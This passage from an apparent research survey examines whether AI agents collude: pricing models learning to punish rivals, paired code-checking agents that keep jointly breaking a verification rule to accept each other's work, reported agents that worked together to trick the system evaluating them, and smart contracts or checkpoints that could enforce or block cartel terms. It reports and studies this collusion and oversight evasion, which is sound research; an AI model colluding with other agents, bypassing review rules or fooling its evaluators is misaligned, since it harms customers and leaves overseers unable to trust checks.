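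Suppose two sellers both charge $1.81, and in the copy of the market one of them has to charge $1.63. If the other seller cuts its price in the copy but not in the original market, it must be responding to the forced cut. A seller that cared only about its current profit would also lower its price, by roughly 40% of the forced cut. Tran and Yu therefore counted a response as punishment only if it was larger than that and the forced cut was unprofitable for the seller that made it.

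They used this test on small language models that had learned to set prices through reinforcement learning. The results depended on the rival a model had trained against:

- Models that trained against copies of themselves learned to charge roughly the competitive price, and they ignored price cuts.
- Models that trained against a rival that always copied their last price learned to keep prices high. Two copies of such a model earned 1.5 times the competitive profit, but neither responded when the other undercut it. A 10% price cut therefore paid.
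- Models that trained against a rival that often undercut them learned to match its cuts. Two copies earned almost the same profit as the previous pair, but now a 10% cut lost money.

Prices and profits alone would not have distinguished the last two pairs. Even the pair that punished cheating did so too weakly to make price cuts of up to 5% unprofitable. Only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced a pair that enforced high prices, and two of those did so narrowly.

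Models with no special training rarely punished rivals. Tran and Yu tested nine in a pricing game, and only GPT-5.2 did so, but it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Several other models also wrote about retaliation but never carried it out, so what a model writes is poor evidence of whether it would enforce a cartel. Larger models, or models with more training, might learn to punish more effectively.

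### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Agents can also keep breaking a rule together after they stop gaining from it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work on code. A rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete record of how the partner had done it. The record was always too long to send, so following the rule meant rejecting everything. But agents earned 10 points for each correct verdict, and the work was usually good, so accepting it earned more points.

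Cahyono waited until both agents in a pair had broken the rule together twice, saved the history of their interaction, and restarted from it with one change at a time. The table shows how often both agents still accepted each other's work, across 15 pairs for each of three models.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
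| The agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each violation costs 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Each violation costs 10 points, and an audit message explains why | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Both agents lose their memory and the reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty may have been too small. It only cancelled the 10 points for a correct verdict, so an agent that broke the rule to accept good work was no worse off than one that rejected it.

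When one agent was replaced, the newcomer followed the rule only if the reward had also stopped, and even then the remaining agent often kept breaking it. If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to break the rule too. The pair was colluding again within five rounds in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, 13 of 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs. Bringing in a different model did not prevent this.

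The most effective change was letting the agents send complete records, which made the rule possible to follow. After that, they accepted only 2 of the 135 examples of faulty work that Cahyono planted.

These agents had little to gain by betraying each other, whereas a member of a price-fixing cartel can usually profit by undercutting its partners. The agents were more like colleagues who have got used to ignoring an impractical rule. The results therefore show that collusion can persist through memory and habit, but not that it would survive a strong incentive to cheat.

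Similar cooperation has reportedly happened outside planned studies of collusion. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports on incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents worked together to trick the system that was evaluating them, and some ended their own runs to get information for the others.

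### An enforced rule against collusion

Enforcement can also work against a cartel. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which two companies, both run by language models, repeatedly decided how much of several products to make. The more they made of a product, the lower its price. The companies could collude by dividing the products between them, so that each faced little competition.

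The researchers compared three versions of the market, with 90 runs of each. One had no rule against collusion, one gave the models a written prohibition, and one had a system that checked the market's results for signs of collusion and imposed penalties under published rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without a rule and 5.6% of runs with enforcement. The written prohibition made no reliable difference.

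This seems to conflict with Sajja and colleagues' finding that an instruction greatly reduced cheating. One possible explanation is that a model can easily detect when it is breaking a contract it has just signed, but may not recognise that the prohibition applies when two companies gradually divide a market without ever agreeing to. Enforcement based on market results doesn't depend on the models recognising this.

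The companies in this experiment could not opt out of the rules. Members of a cartel would be unlikely to volunteer for a contract that fined them, so a marketplace or regulator would have to require it. The system also relied on public market data, so a bribe paid through a hidden account would be harder to detect.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no research preprint appears to describe an experiment in which AI agents could write enforceable bribes, threats or cartel terms. Agents in the collusion experiments could not make binding contracts, and the experiments that did allow such contracts included no outsiders for the agents to harm.

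*CoopEval* comes closest to testing whether AI agents will use contracts to collude. In one of its games, two players each choose a price from $2 to $5. Both do well if both choose $5, but each can gain by slightly undercutting the other. A contract that penalises undercutting has the same form as a price-fixing agreement. But the game has no customers, so the models did not have to decide whether to harm anyone. Their willingness to sign such a contract is not evidence that they would sign a real cartel agreement.

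Threats are even further from what researchers have tested. In the games that Wyse et al. and Tewolde et al. studied, a contract needed the players' approval. The Red player could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but could not first bind itself to refuse every other deal. The extortion that Landis and Schwartzbach analysed depends on one player being able to make that commitment without the others' approval.

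Language models can already write the kind of conditional program that such a commitment would need. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that analysed an opponent's code and chose their moves accordingly, like the programs in Tennenholtz's theory. The best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs.

Duclaux and colleagues studied how much information these programs need about each other to cooperate. They apply the work to a system in which AI agents are supposed to check one another, where cooperation between the agents is collusion against the people relying on them. One program they analysed cooperates only if it can find a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate too. Two copies of it can cooperate, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. In simulations where programs had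 only partial information about their opponents, more information led to more cooperation. These were simple programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, not language models, but a public smart contract could give real agents similar information by letting each read exactly what the other had committed to do.

A smart contract could also punish undercutting, which Tran and Yu's agents mostly failed to learn to do. In the pair that kept prices high but ignored undercutting, an agent that cut its price by 10% gained a total of about 0.39 times one period's competitive profit. The threat of losing a deposit larger than that would deter the cut, without either agent having to learn how to fight a price war. The agents would only have to agree to the contract and keep enough money in it, but no experiment has yet shown whether they would.

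Researchers could test whether agents are willing to collude and whether they need an enforced contract to do so. They could offer agents a contract that pays them at a third player's expense and an equally profitable one that harms nobody, each with and without enforcement. If agents refused the harmful contract in both conditions, they would be unwilling to collude. If they signed it but kept to it only when a machine enforced it, their collusion would depend on enforcement.

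### Wallets and smart contracts

An AI agent that has a private key and software for sending transactions can use smart contracts much as a person can. What it can do on its own depends on how much money its user puts in the account and which actions the software allows without approval.

Many useful agreements are hard for an ordinary smart contract to check. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes contracts that would pay an agent only after an AI judge, acting as an oracle, had decided that its work met the agreed terms. The ordinary-language contracts in the trading game worked similarly, and Wyse and colleagues found their judge highly accurate. But judging moves on a small board is much easier than judging complicated work, and an agent might try to deceive or bribe the judge.

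*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a way to enforce an agreement without a blockchain. Two parties sign a formal contract and choose a third party they both trust to run a checkpoint called an Airlock. The Airlock blocks every action an agent tries to take through it, such as making a payment or opening a document, unless the agent supplies a valid proof that the action obeys the contract. This guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how the agent reasons.

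The current Airlock design covers one agent under one contract. It can't correct a contract that fails to express what the parties wanted, and its proofs show only that an action follows the terms, whatever the terms are for. Unlike a smart contract on a public blockchain, an Airlock has an operator. The operator could refuse to enforce a bribe or a cartel agreement, and a court could order the operator to stop enforcing one.
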